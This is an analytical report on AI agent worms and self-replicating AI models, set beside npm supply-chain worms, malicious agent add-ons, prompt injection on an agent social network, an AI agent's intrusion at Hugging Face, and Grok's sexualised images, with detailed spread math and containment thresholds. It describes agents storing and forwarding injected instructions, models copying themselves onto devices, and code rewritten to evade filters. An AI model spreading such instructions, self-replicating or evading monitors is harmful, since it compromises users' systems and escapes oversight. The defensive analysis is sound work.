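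The layout of the network also affected how far the idea spread. When the first agent could reach only one other, which had to persuade the rest, few of the remaining agents adopted the idea. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas pose a "real but currently limited risk". Their experiment is too small to measure a doubling time, since going from one infected agent to six takes fewer than three doublings.

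### AgentWorm's two reproduction numbers

*AgentWorm* uses its measured success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. The projection assumes five contacts per cycle, a figure the researchers call conservative but did not measure. In the main scenario, operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

The paper uses the symbol R₀ for two different quantities. One is the number of new infections that each infected agent causes per cycle early in the outbreak, which ranges from 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 to 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. The other compares the rate of infection with the rate of cleaning:

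ln(1 + k × s) / −ln(1 − c)

Here k is the number of contacts per cycle, s is the success rate and c is the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. When c is 5%, this ratio is between 21 and 32. It is much larger because it covers the whole time an agent stays infected. Only this ratio is a reproduction number in the usual sense.

A team that mistook 2.0 for the reproduction number would respond far too weakly. It would expect to stop the outbreak by blocking half of all transmissions, but each infected agent would still cause one new infection per cycle, and with 5% cleaning the number of infected agents would grow by a factor of 1.9 every cycle. The true reproduction number is 21, so a defence has to block more than 95% of transmissions if cleaning stays at 5%.

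If R is that ratio, the outbreak settles where new infections balance cleaning, with a share of 1 − 1/R of all agents infected. *AgentWorm* also projects the outcome if operators clean half of all infected agents per cycle. The last column of this table follows from the same equations.

| Model | Success rate | New infections per cycle | Long-run share infected, 5% cleaning | Long-run share infected, 50% cleaning | Cleaning per cycle that stops the spread |
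|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| GLM-5, Nemotron-3 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 97% | 58% | 81% |

The spread stops when the ratio falls to 1, which happens when

c = (k × s) / (1 + k × s)

With Kimi-K2.5, one infected agent infects two more in a cycle, making three. Operators must clean two of the three, or 67%, to return to the original number. With MiniMax-M2.5, one becomes 5.2, and operators must clean 4.2, or 81%.

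*AgentWorm* concludes that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent an outbreak across the whole population, but its projections for five contacts stop at a cleaning rate of 50%. Its equations show that faster cleaning would work in principle, but agents could stay infected for only 1.2 to 1.5 cycles on average. That is too short for any process that relies on owners to notice a problem and repair their agents by hand.

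The paper doesn't say how many hours a cycle takes, so the worm's speed is uncertain. With 5% cleaning, infections double every 0.43 to 0.66 cycles. If a cycle takes an hour, the doubling time is 26 to 40 minutes. If agents interact only once a day, it is 10 to 16 hours. To set a threshold, a platform would need to know how often its agents contact new peers, which it can measure before any outbreak.

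A platform could also limit each agent to one contact per cycle, which would lower the rate of cleaning needed to stop the worm from 67–81% to 29–46%. This limit only slows the spread when used alone, but it could make a realistic rate of cleaning sufficient.

The projection's success rate leaves out agents that pass on the worm without carrying out its harmful instructions. If the calculation instead uses the share of trials in which agents passed it on, which was 55% to 95% depending on the model, the required cleaning rises to 73–83%. However, the researchers expect a real outbreak to be slower because real chat channels are busier than the simulated ones, people may notice strange requests, and some owners change the default settings.

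### Signs of an instruction worm

A worm can spread without triggering the most obvious indicator, harmful commands. *AgentWorm* tested a setting that restricts which commands agents may run. The setting blocked every harmful command, but 75% of agents still stored the worm's instructions and 70% passed them on, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. A security team that counted harmful commands would have seen none while the worm spread almost as fast as before. The virus throttles of 2003 were misleading in a similar way, because they cut a worm's traffic without protecting the machines.

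A change to an agent's startup file soon after a message from another agent is a more direct sign of infection. Repeated content can also help with detection. The web and add-on versions of AgentWorm used the same address or package each time, so one filter could catch every copy. The plain-message version changed its wording as it spread, so a filter would have to recognise the meaning of the instructions.

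Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their persuasive messages often shared words such as "resonance", "echoes" and "frequency". A platform could easily search for these words, but ideas can spread without them, so their absence is only weak evidence that nothing is spreading. It would be easier to notice agents abandoning their assigned tasks for the same new one.

Warnings protected agents much better in some experiments than in others. A short warning nearly eliminated the spread of persuasive ideas, while the most specific warning tested against AgentWorm lowered its success rate only from 65% to 37%. At five contacts per cycle, that reduction would lower the share of infected agents that must be cleaned each cycle to stop the worm's growth from 76% to 65%. The location of the worm's instructions probably explains the difference. AgentWorm writes them into the agent's own configuration,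 next to the warning, and the models often treated both as equally authoritative and followed the more detailed one. An operator who has tested a warning against one worm can't assume that it works against another.

Isolation was far more reliable. When OpenClaw ran each agent's tools in a sandbox, a temporary environment whose changes disappear afterwards, the worm could not store its instructions, and no infection succeeded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites this result as evidence that the worm is "not literally unstoppable". However, *AgentWorm* found that the sandbox was off in every public OpenClaw configuration file it examined, including 14 from active deployments and 36 backups. An operator could make switching on the sandbox a pre-committed action, provided someone has first checked which legitimate functions would stop working.

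### A worm that runs its own model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a paper led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model fits on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers released the worm into a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each machine had at least one weakness, such as outdated software or a default password.

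Over 15 runs, the worm took about five days on average to reach half the network. After seven days it had installed running copies on an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Across all runs it made 954 attempts to take over a machine, and 306 of them led to a new copy. The worm was slow because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. By contrast, Slammer sent the same 376 bytes to every address.

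Going from one copy to 16.5 in five days takes about four doublings, so the doubling time would have been roughly 30 hours if growth had been exponential. The same calculation over the full seven days gives 39 hours. Both figures are rough because growth was "initially linear" and then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. At a steady 3.3 machines a day, the worm would take about 15 hours to go from two machines to four, but almost two and a half days to go from eight to 16. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would become exponential in a larger one.

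The test conditions probably made the worm spread faster than it would in a real company. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none ran security software that would have intervened. In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs answered the worm's queries, so it never had to wait for the few captured machines that had GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed a working model on captured GPU machines in 69% of 32 attempts. Future worms may be faster, though, because the worm's model dated from 2025 and most failed break-ins came from errors in the code that model wrote, which better models would make less often.

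Some of the worm's activity is visible from outside. It contacted its other copies through unusual network ports, installed its own login keys and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. About two attempts failed for every one that succeeded, so a defender who records failures could have a warning before the first infection. These signs may not last, because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they note that an attacker could use the model to work out how to evade detection. The worm also rewrote parts of its own code on several occasions when an attempt failed.

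A single patch would not stop this worm either, because it looks for a different weakness on each machine. When the researchers gave it public information about flaws disclosed after the model's training, it also took control of machines in 41 of 67 attempts using those flaws. A response that blocks one technique, like the content filters in *Internet Quarantine*, would therefore stop only some infections. Defenders would have to cut off infected machines one by one, as with blacklisting. At a doubling time of 30 hours, each infected machine causes one new infection about every 43 hours, so defenders would have to find and isolate each machine within that time, compared with 20 minutes for Code Red.

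The experiment also suggests a faster response within an organisation. Only five of the 33 machines had a designated GPU. Machines without one could not run the model, so they forwarded their queries to those that could. If an organisation isolated its GPU machines and blocked connections to GPU machines outside, the remaining copies of the worm would lose access to the model. Shutting down only some of the infected GPU machines would not be enough, because the worm redirects its queries to the others and can reinfect repaired machines.

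### Spreading without data centres

A worm with a model small enough for ordinary devices would not have this weakness. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study published by Anthropic, tested how close such a worm is to being possible. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) ran on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters, slowly, by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. A worm using this setup would have to take over 15 boxes before it could run one new copy of the model.

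In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman planted a worm in a simulated network of eight machines that behaved like Android devices. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

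They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to spread from one device to a million. But it might speed up. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If set-up were the main obstacle to spreading, this could nearly halve the doubling time during the outbreak. A threshold based on the first few generations would then be too high.

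### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated", so the worm needed no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the simplified tests omitted some security steps.

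The missing passwords matter most for estimates of speed, because a test with open access can't measure what share of the worm's attempts would succeed on real devices. The doubling time of days is therefore a projection rather than an observed rate. Kurtzer's criticism applies less to the Toronto experiment, in which the worm had to break into every machine, but those machines had no active defences. Neither study tested a worm that had to break in, install its own model and avoid security software in the same run.

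Another objection is that large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data through a monitored network would attract attention. Security experts raise this point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, in response to a different self-replication study. It is a good argument against worms based on the most powerful models, but a weaker one for a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes up about 5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. A transfer of that size would be unusual for a smart oven, but few households monitor the traffic of such devices.

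Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who commented on the Toronto manuscript but wasn't directly involved in the research, called the work a "wake-up call". The evidence is consistent with both views, since ordinary network defences would still hinder these worms, but the experiments show that an attacker no longer has to write a separate attack for each type of machine.

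### Who can act on a trigger

A company that hosts the model behind many agents is well placed to detect an instruction worm, because the worm's text has to pass through the model to have any effect. The company could count how many customers' agents receive instructions to store and forward similar text, and have a filter ready to block those instructions. Suppose the company wants to keep infections below 1,000, can see half of the infected agents, and infections double every 40 minutes. If the filter takes effect within four hours, infections double six times before then, so the trigger must fire at about eight observed cases. If the company needs eight hours, perhaps because the decision waits for the morning shift, infections double 12 times, and no trigger would be early enough because even one infection would grow past 1,000.

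One provider can protect only its own customers. If it serves a third of all agents, AgentWorm would keep spreading among the rest, since stopping it with 5% cleaning requires blocking more than 95% of transmissions. The provider's pre-committed actions should therefore include sending a sample of the worm to other providers and to the platforms where agents exchange messages. A marketplace can remove an infected add-on for all agents, whichever models they use. No model provider can see agents that run an open-weight model on their owner's machine, so the marketplace or messaging platform may be the only company able to protect them.

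No provider can switch off a self-hosting worm, so whoever runs the network should set the response trigger. If a company ran the Toronto network, wanted no more than five of its 33 machines infected, and could isolate infected machines within a day, it would have to act at about three infections. If it needed three days, it would have to act at the first infection. The company may need to act on a single strong sign, such as an unexpected model running on one of its machines, and it should isolate suspicious machines before repairing them.

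Nobody is in charge of the whole network when a worm spreads across home devices. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its model from a public website rather than carry it. The website's operator could then watch for a surge of downloads from household devices and block them, though copies of the worm could still pass the model directly to each other. Internet providers could disconnect infected devices, and manufacturers could repair the flaws, if someone alerted them and they had agreed in advance to act. A doubling time of days would leave time for this coordination, but it would have to include companies in many countries.

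The two kinds of worm may also overlap. The Toronto researchers note that a future worm could steal the access keys that companies use to query commercial models. Model providers would then see part of its activity and could cancel the keys, but the worm could continue on its own model.

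## Real outbreaks on software and agent platforms, 2025 to 2026

Worms can also spread on platforms whose operator can remove every infected item. The best-documented example is Shai-Hulud, which spread through the software registry npm in September 2025 and again that November. It was conventional malware and did not use an AI model, but it copied itself on a platform that a single company controls. Researchers recorded when many of the infected packages appeared, which makes it possible to compare how fast the worm spread with how fast the operator responded.

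### How Shai-Hulud copied itself

npm belongs to the software company GitHub and distributes packages, which are reusable pieces of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for an npm token, a key that lets software publish packages without anyone logging in. It then added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could change and published new versions of them, according to Krebs on Security (2025). It also stole other credentials and posted them publicly on GitHub.

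The worm could steal credentials from anyone who installed an infected package, but it could spread further only through developers with a valid token. Pandya, van der Zee and Brown (2025), in *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages*, point out that the worm would eventually run out of tokens to steal. Its reproduction number therefore depended on how many developers with tokens installed an infected version before npm removed it.

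### The September wave

The first known infected package appeared at 17:58:50 UTC on Sunday 14 September, according to ReversingLabs. Within about a minute, npm held seven packages containing the same malicious file. More followed in bursts. Pandya and colleagues recorded the time and approximate size of most bursts, and the running totals below are based on their figures.

| End of burst or group of bursts (UTC) | New malicious versions | Running total |
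|---|---|---|
| 14 September, 17:58 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 September, 20:45 | more than 25 | about 30 |
| 14 September, 21:03 | about 17 | about 50 |
| 15 September, 01:12 | about 10 | about 60 |
| 15 September, 13:14 | more than 100 | about 160 |
| 15 September, 23:43 | more than 50 | about 210 |
| 16 September, 01:14 | nearly 100 | about 310 |
| 16 September, 07:11 | about 110 | about 420 |
| 16 September, 11:09 | no separate count | 526 in the final list |

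Growth from 7 to 50 in three hours implies a doubling time of about 65 minutes, but the attacker probably caused much of it. The worm could not edit itself, and four versions appeared in those three hours, so the attacker must have released each one separately. The following day gives a better estimate of how fast the worm spread by itself. One version appeared in eight separate bursts between 04:58 and 13:14, which suggests that it kept reaching new accounts. The total rose from about 60 to 160 in 12 hours, a doubling time of about eight and a half hours. The worm's own doubling time may have been longer, because the attacker could have planted some of those packages too.

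The totals count versions, and the worm infected some packages repeatedly. For example, @operato/board appears in the final list 17 times. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 versions. The number of packages also doubled every eight to nine hours on average, growing from 7 to 195 in 41 hours.

Outsiders noticed the worm first, though accounts differ on who they were. Socket (2025), a security company, credits Daniel dos Santos Pereira, while *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised* (Kurmi, 2025) credits a user called franky47. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) treats Socket's warning of 15 September as the first public disclosure. Socket described a version of the worm that did not exist until 15:35 UTC that day, so the warning came at least 21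 hours after the first infected package. It mentioned just over 40 packages, when about 160 malicious versions had already appeared. Some of those versions were repeat infections, but the first responders clearly saw only part of the outbreak.

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) gives an earlier date, saying the company was notified on 14 September. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages (probably a count of versions) and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. It describes the removals as immediate, but if its date is right, infected packages kept appearing for at least 28 hours after the notification. That minimum assumes the notification came at the last minute of 14 September, California time.

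With a doubling time of eight and a half hours, the number of malicious versions grows almost tenfold in 28 hours. An operator that takes 28 hours to block matching uploads would have to start at about ten versions to keep the total below 100, and the worm passed ten within three hours. An operator that could block them within two hours could wait until there were about 85.

The upload block worked like the content filters in *Internet Quarantine*, but it is unclear whether the block ended the outbreak, because the worm may have run short of tokens. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Krebs on Security on 16 September that the worm had infected no new packages for about six hours, though new versions of infected ones still appeared. He warned that a single developer starting work on the US east coast could set it off again. Some earlier bursts had been more than four hours apart,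 so six quiet hours were weak grounds for standing down.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), on 23 September. The alert could still help companies clean up, but it came a week too late to help contain the first wave.

### The November wave

The second wave spread faster. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* dates the first 37 infected npm packages to 03:16 UTC on 24 November. This version could infect up to 100 packages with each stolen token. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages across 1,092 versions. The last one Datadog's researchers saw appeared at 18:00 the same day.

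The number of infected packages grew from 37 to 796 in just under 15 hours, doubling every 3.3 hours on average. The early pace was probably faster, because Datadog Security Labs found that most of the credential theft happened that morning. Again, not all of this growth came from the worm spreading itself. ilert traces the infection of packages from the software company PostHog to a token the attacker had stolen on 18 November, six days before the worm appeared on npm.

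Padhy's *Shai-Hulud* reports that Eriksen alerted AsyncAPI, the project that owned most of the first infected packages, at 10:02. The team acknowledged the report at 10:32 and was revoking its npm tokens by 10:42. Nearly seven hours had passed between the first infected packages and Eriksen's report, but the team took only 40 minutes to start revoking tokens. Better monitoring could therefore have saved far more time than a faster response team. Aikido's software had already flagged packages, and the alerts were waiting in a queue when Eriksen started work.

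In *Shai Hulud 2.0*, Eriksen reports that the attackers released an infected extension on OpenVSX, a marketplace for code-editor add-ons, at 23:36 UTC on 23 November. This was more than three and a half hours, or about one doubling time, before they released the first infected npm package. If the two platforms had agreed to share samples, the warning could have come earlier, provided somebody had recognised the extension as malicious.

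Owners could not always remove their own packages. Chehab (2025), in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack*, describes how the software company Postman withdrew 13 infected packages at 10:11 UTC but could not withdraw the other four itself, because other public packages depended on them. The last ones stayed up until 11:30. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Chehab puts their total time online at about six hours. A response plan that relies on package owners to remove infected packages would fail in such cases, so the registry also needs authority to remove them.

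| | September 2025 (UTC) | November 2025 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| First known malicious npm package | 14 September, 17:58 | 24 November, 03:16 |
| First detection | 14 or 15 September | 24 November, before 10:02 |
| First public warning | 15 September, after 15:35 | 24 November, by about 10:32 |
| Removals | under way by 16 September | under way by 24 November, 10:11 |
| Last new packages recorded | 16 September, 11:09 | 24 November, 18:00 |
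| Infected packages | 195 | 796 |

The November public-warning time is when AsyncAPI began informing its users. Government warnings came sooner than in September but still after the outbreak. NCSC NZ's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) is timed at 11 am on 25 November, New Zealand time (22:00 UTC on 24 November), four hours after the last new package.

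### Harm that continued after the removals

Harm continued after new infected packages stopped appearing. Trigger.dev, a software company, reports that one of its engineers installed an infected package at about 20:27 UTC on 24 November, more than two hours after Datadog Security Labs saw the last new infected package. The attackers used the engineer's stolen credentials to enter the company's GitHub organisation. The company's own packages stayed clean, so a count of infected packages would not have included the case.

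The worm published stolen data in new public folders, or repositories, on GitHub, so counting them was another way to track its spread. Particle News cites the security company Wiz's count of more than 25,000 repositories from about 350 users, with about 1,000 more appearing every half hour. That is more than 70 repositories per user, so the repository count greatly overstates the number of victims. The user count may understate it, because the worm sometimes published one victim's data through another victim's account. The steady rate of new repositories means that the total was no longer growing exponentially.

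Eriksen found that the worm sometimes copied only its starter file into a package, without the file that did the spreading, so those packages could not infect anyone. Removing them still matters for security, but a team estimating the reproduction number should not count them.

Containment could also cause damage. If the November worm found no usable GitHub or npm credentials, it tried to delete the user's files. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a later version that wiped data when its victim revoked a stolen token. Revoking tokens is an obvious pre-committed action against a worm that spreads by stealing them, but staff should disconnect an infected machine first. A registry that revokes thousands of tokens at once cannot disconnect its users' machines, so it would have to weigh the lost files against further spread.

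### Later waves and AI coding tools

Similar worms kept appearing in 2026. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded two campaigns in April. On 11 May, attackers compromised TanStack, a popular set of web-development packages, and their worm then spread to other owners' packages. According to NewMaxx, 84 malicious versions at TanStack led to at least 373 across npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python.

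One security company flagged the TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, yet another counted 401 malicious npm versions before the attack ended (The Machine Herald, 2026). Detection was many hours faster than in September 2025, but the number of malicious versions still more than quadrupled. TanStack had already adopted two-factor authentication and trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. GitHub had recommended both after the first wave. The worm took over the project's automated publishing process and used it to obtain valid tokens (Walton, 2026, *Mini Shai Hulud*).

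Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that in another wave on 4 August, a worm called CHAINDROP infected more than 400 npm packages. The worm also placed settings files for the AI coding tool Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code in other people's projects. Microsoft describes this as an additional path from one developer to the next. That path would stay open even if the registry removed every infected package.

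CHAINDROP used AI tools to reach new victims, but it still spread mainly through automatic republishing with stolen tokens. A worm called Sandworm_Mode appeared in February 2026 and came closer to an agent worm. SecurityWeek reports that it planted instructions that made AI coding assistants hand over passwords and keys, and that it called an AI model on the infected machine to rename variables and rearrange its own code, which could get it past an upload filter. It still used stolen npm and GitHub credentials to spread, and none of these accounts describes an AI model that chose targets or planned attacks, as the one in the Toronto experiment did. npm has since removed all of the worm's malicious packages.

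GitHub responded to the repeated waves with limits that are always on. GitHub (2026) lists several, including an optional rule that a person must approve each new version before it becomes available. During the first Shai-Hulud wave, Nicholas Weaver, who helped analyse Slammer in 2003, had called for human approval to be mandatory. Another change makes GitHub's automatic updating tool wait until a new version is at least three days old. Both 2025 waves stopped producing new packages less than two days after they started, so a project that waited three days would probably have avoided them.

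Kurmi, whose company sells a similar waiting period, argues that researchers detect most such attacks within 24 hours. The delay protects users only if somebody examines new packages in that time. It also doesn't cover a developer who installs a package by hand. GitHub exempts security updates because delaying those would leave known flaws open for longer.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the personal AI agent program that researchers used to test AgentWorm, has a marketplace called ClawHub where users can install "skills" that give their agents new abilities. In late January 2026, attackers began uploading data-stealing skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools. Fortune (2026) reports that one reached ClawHub's front page and led users to paste in a command that downloaded harmful code.

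Secure Blink (2026) reports that the number of known malicious skills rose from at least 14 by 29 January to more than 230 by 1 February, some of them on GitHub. According to SC Media, Koi Security then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,184 by 5 February. An exponential curve fitted to the first and last figures gives a doubling time of about 26 hours.

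That estimate would be misleading, because the same report traces all 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The attackers planted skills repeatedly, and nothing in these reports suggests that an infected agent uploaded one itself. Researchers also searched more thoroughly, which explains part of the increase. People had to install the attackers' skills on ClawHub, unlike the infected add-ons in the AgentWorm experiment.

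The two outbreaks also call for different responses. Closing 12 accounts would have stopped this campaign until the attackers opened new ones, but closing the accounts infected by Shai-Hulud would have locked out its victims. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish freely. Its first reported countermeasure was a button for users to report suspicious skills, added on 2 or 3 February, about a week after the first uploads. A limit on how many skills a new account can publish would have slowed the campaign from the first day.

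### Hidden instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. An instruction worm could spread through its posts because agents both read and publish them. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January. It identifies 506 attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. These attempts equal about 2.6% of the number of posts.

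The most active manipulators included accounts called "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan". A researcher quoted in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* explains that people had instructed these agents to behave that way. This suggests the manipulation was planted, at least for the most prolific accounts. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that about 10% of a much larger sample of 137,014 items were injection attempts. The rise from 2.6% doesn't show that instructions were spreading, because the two studies used different samples and may have counted different things as attempts.

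Raw counts are even less reliable on a new platform. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook grew from 149 agents to 27,269 within days. If this growth took the study's full nine days, the number of agents doubled about every 29 hours. If a constant share of agents had posted malicious instructions, the number of such posts would have doubled just as fast, even if no agent had infected another.

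The Decoder describes a test in which researchers at Zenity Labs published posts linking to their own website, and more than 1,000 agents followed the link within a week. The researchers deliberately stopped at this harmless visit, whereas a worm would also need the agents to publish the link for others. The test therefore shows that one source can reach many agents, but it does not provide a reproduction number.

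### An indicator that separates spread from planting

The number of malicious items can rise in the same way whether one person uploads them all or each victim creates more. A better indicator is the number of accounts that start publishing malicious content after receiving it, per account already publishing it. Shai-Hulud would score high on this measure because its packages came from established developers whose machines had just run the worm. The ClawHub campaign would score close to zero, despite its 1,184 skills.

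To establish infection, the operator needs to compare accounts that received the content with similar accounts that did not. Timing alone is not enough, because on a busy platform almost every account has seen some malicious post. Suppose 2% of the agents that read an injected post publish similar instructions within a day, compared with 0.1% of similar agents that did not read it. Reading the post then raises the chance of publishing by 1.9 percentage points. If each such post reaches 100 new agents and each infected agent publishes once, each infected agent infects about 1.9 others, and the outbreak will grow. If the two groups publish such instructions equally often, the operator is probably dealing with planting.

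This comparison requires records of which agents read which posts, which a platform may have but outside researchers usually don't. No published work on Moltbook has made the comparison, so although nobody has documented self-spreading instructions there, they may have existed unnoticed. An operator that has no time for the comparison can instead count the established accounts that suddenly publish the same new content, which is a rougher sign. A company updating all its packages at once could cause a false alarm, so the first action should be mild, such as holding the uploads until a person approves them.

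### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An attack can be automated and fast without spreading by itself. In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published by the company, covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agent was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days of that period. Neither the timeline nor the company's disclosure describes the agent copying itself to other organisations, so the incident has no doubling time.

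Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the first sign of the attack. The company published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record. The intrusion had continued over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day.

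## The surge of sexualised images made with Grok

The best-measured case of viral misuse began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X at the time. Grok has a public account on X, and anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini". The account posted the altered picture in the same thread, where other users could see it and make similar requests.

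### From a few requests to millions of images

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media, months before the surge, that Grok would publicly remove women's clothes from images on X. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the surge and found the first successful request on 17 December. Requests increased on 27 December, and by 30 December there had been hundreds.

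X's new image-editing tool was in use by 29 December, judging by the dates in Red Hot Cyber. That day, a writer for a photography site called the tool's convenience "clearly a concern", according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026). On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article that used an analytics company's counts.

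X acted in two stages. On 8 January it limited Grok's image creation on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Futurism, which dates this step to 9 January, reports that paying users could still undress people in images. The following week X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the ban on altering photos in this way applied worldwide, while the ban on generating such images from scratch applied only where they are illegal.

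Regulators had begun to respond before the first restriction. On 5 January a spokesman for the European Commission called the output illegal. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations that month, and some countries threatened to suspend X or Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, announced its formal investigation on 12 January and updated the notice three days later to welcome X's new measures (Ofcom, 2026).

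### How researchers counted the images

Four counts cover different parts of the surge. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images not selected by content. One of Google's Gemini models classified each image by whether it showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

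The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder reports that the group classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 of those as likely to show children, then applied these proportions to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. It classified the images with an OpenAI model that had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly flagged images. Staff checked every image of a child. The fourth count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, covers 24 hours of posts.

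| Who counted | Period | What counted | Share of images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% | none given |
| New York Times | 31 December–8 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
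| Genevieve Oh | 5–6 January | sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

The shares are more consistent than they look. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire, close to the New York Times figure of 41%. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also counts men and children. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain than its overall total because it is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

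Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour is the most widely quoted. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which reprints the Bloomberg report, compares it with an average of 79 an hour for five other leading sites. Gomez and colleagues, whose framework escalated the incident only after grouping the images together, describe 6,700 as the peak and credit it to AI Forensics, but the AI Forensics report gives no hourly rate. The peak was probably higher, since the New York Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour over nine days and the Center's about 11,400 over eleven. Oh probably captured only some of the account's posts.

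### A jump, exponential growth or a fad

The totals alone don't show whether the surge was a sudden jump or exponential growth. The average number of images Grok's account posted each day rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000. A sudden jump to that level on 31 December would produce the recorded 4.4 million images, but so would exponential growth of about 52% a day from the old average, a doubling time of 39 hours. With exponential growth, the account would have posted only about 53,000 images on 31 December and more than 1.5 million on 8 January.

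The Quint's search results suggest that the first phase was exponential. The count rose from one request to a few hundred in 13 days, which is about eight doublings, or one every 39 hours. If that pace had continued, there would have been around 14,000 requests by 8 January, far fewer than the nearly two million sexualised images Grok made. Steady growth could explain the surge only if The Quint had missed more than 99% of the early requests. A jump is more likely, which fits Conger and colleagues' report that interest "exploded" on the day of Musk's post.

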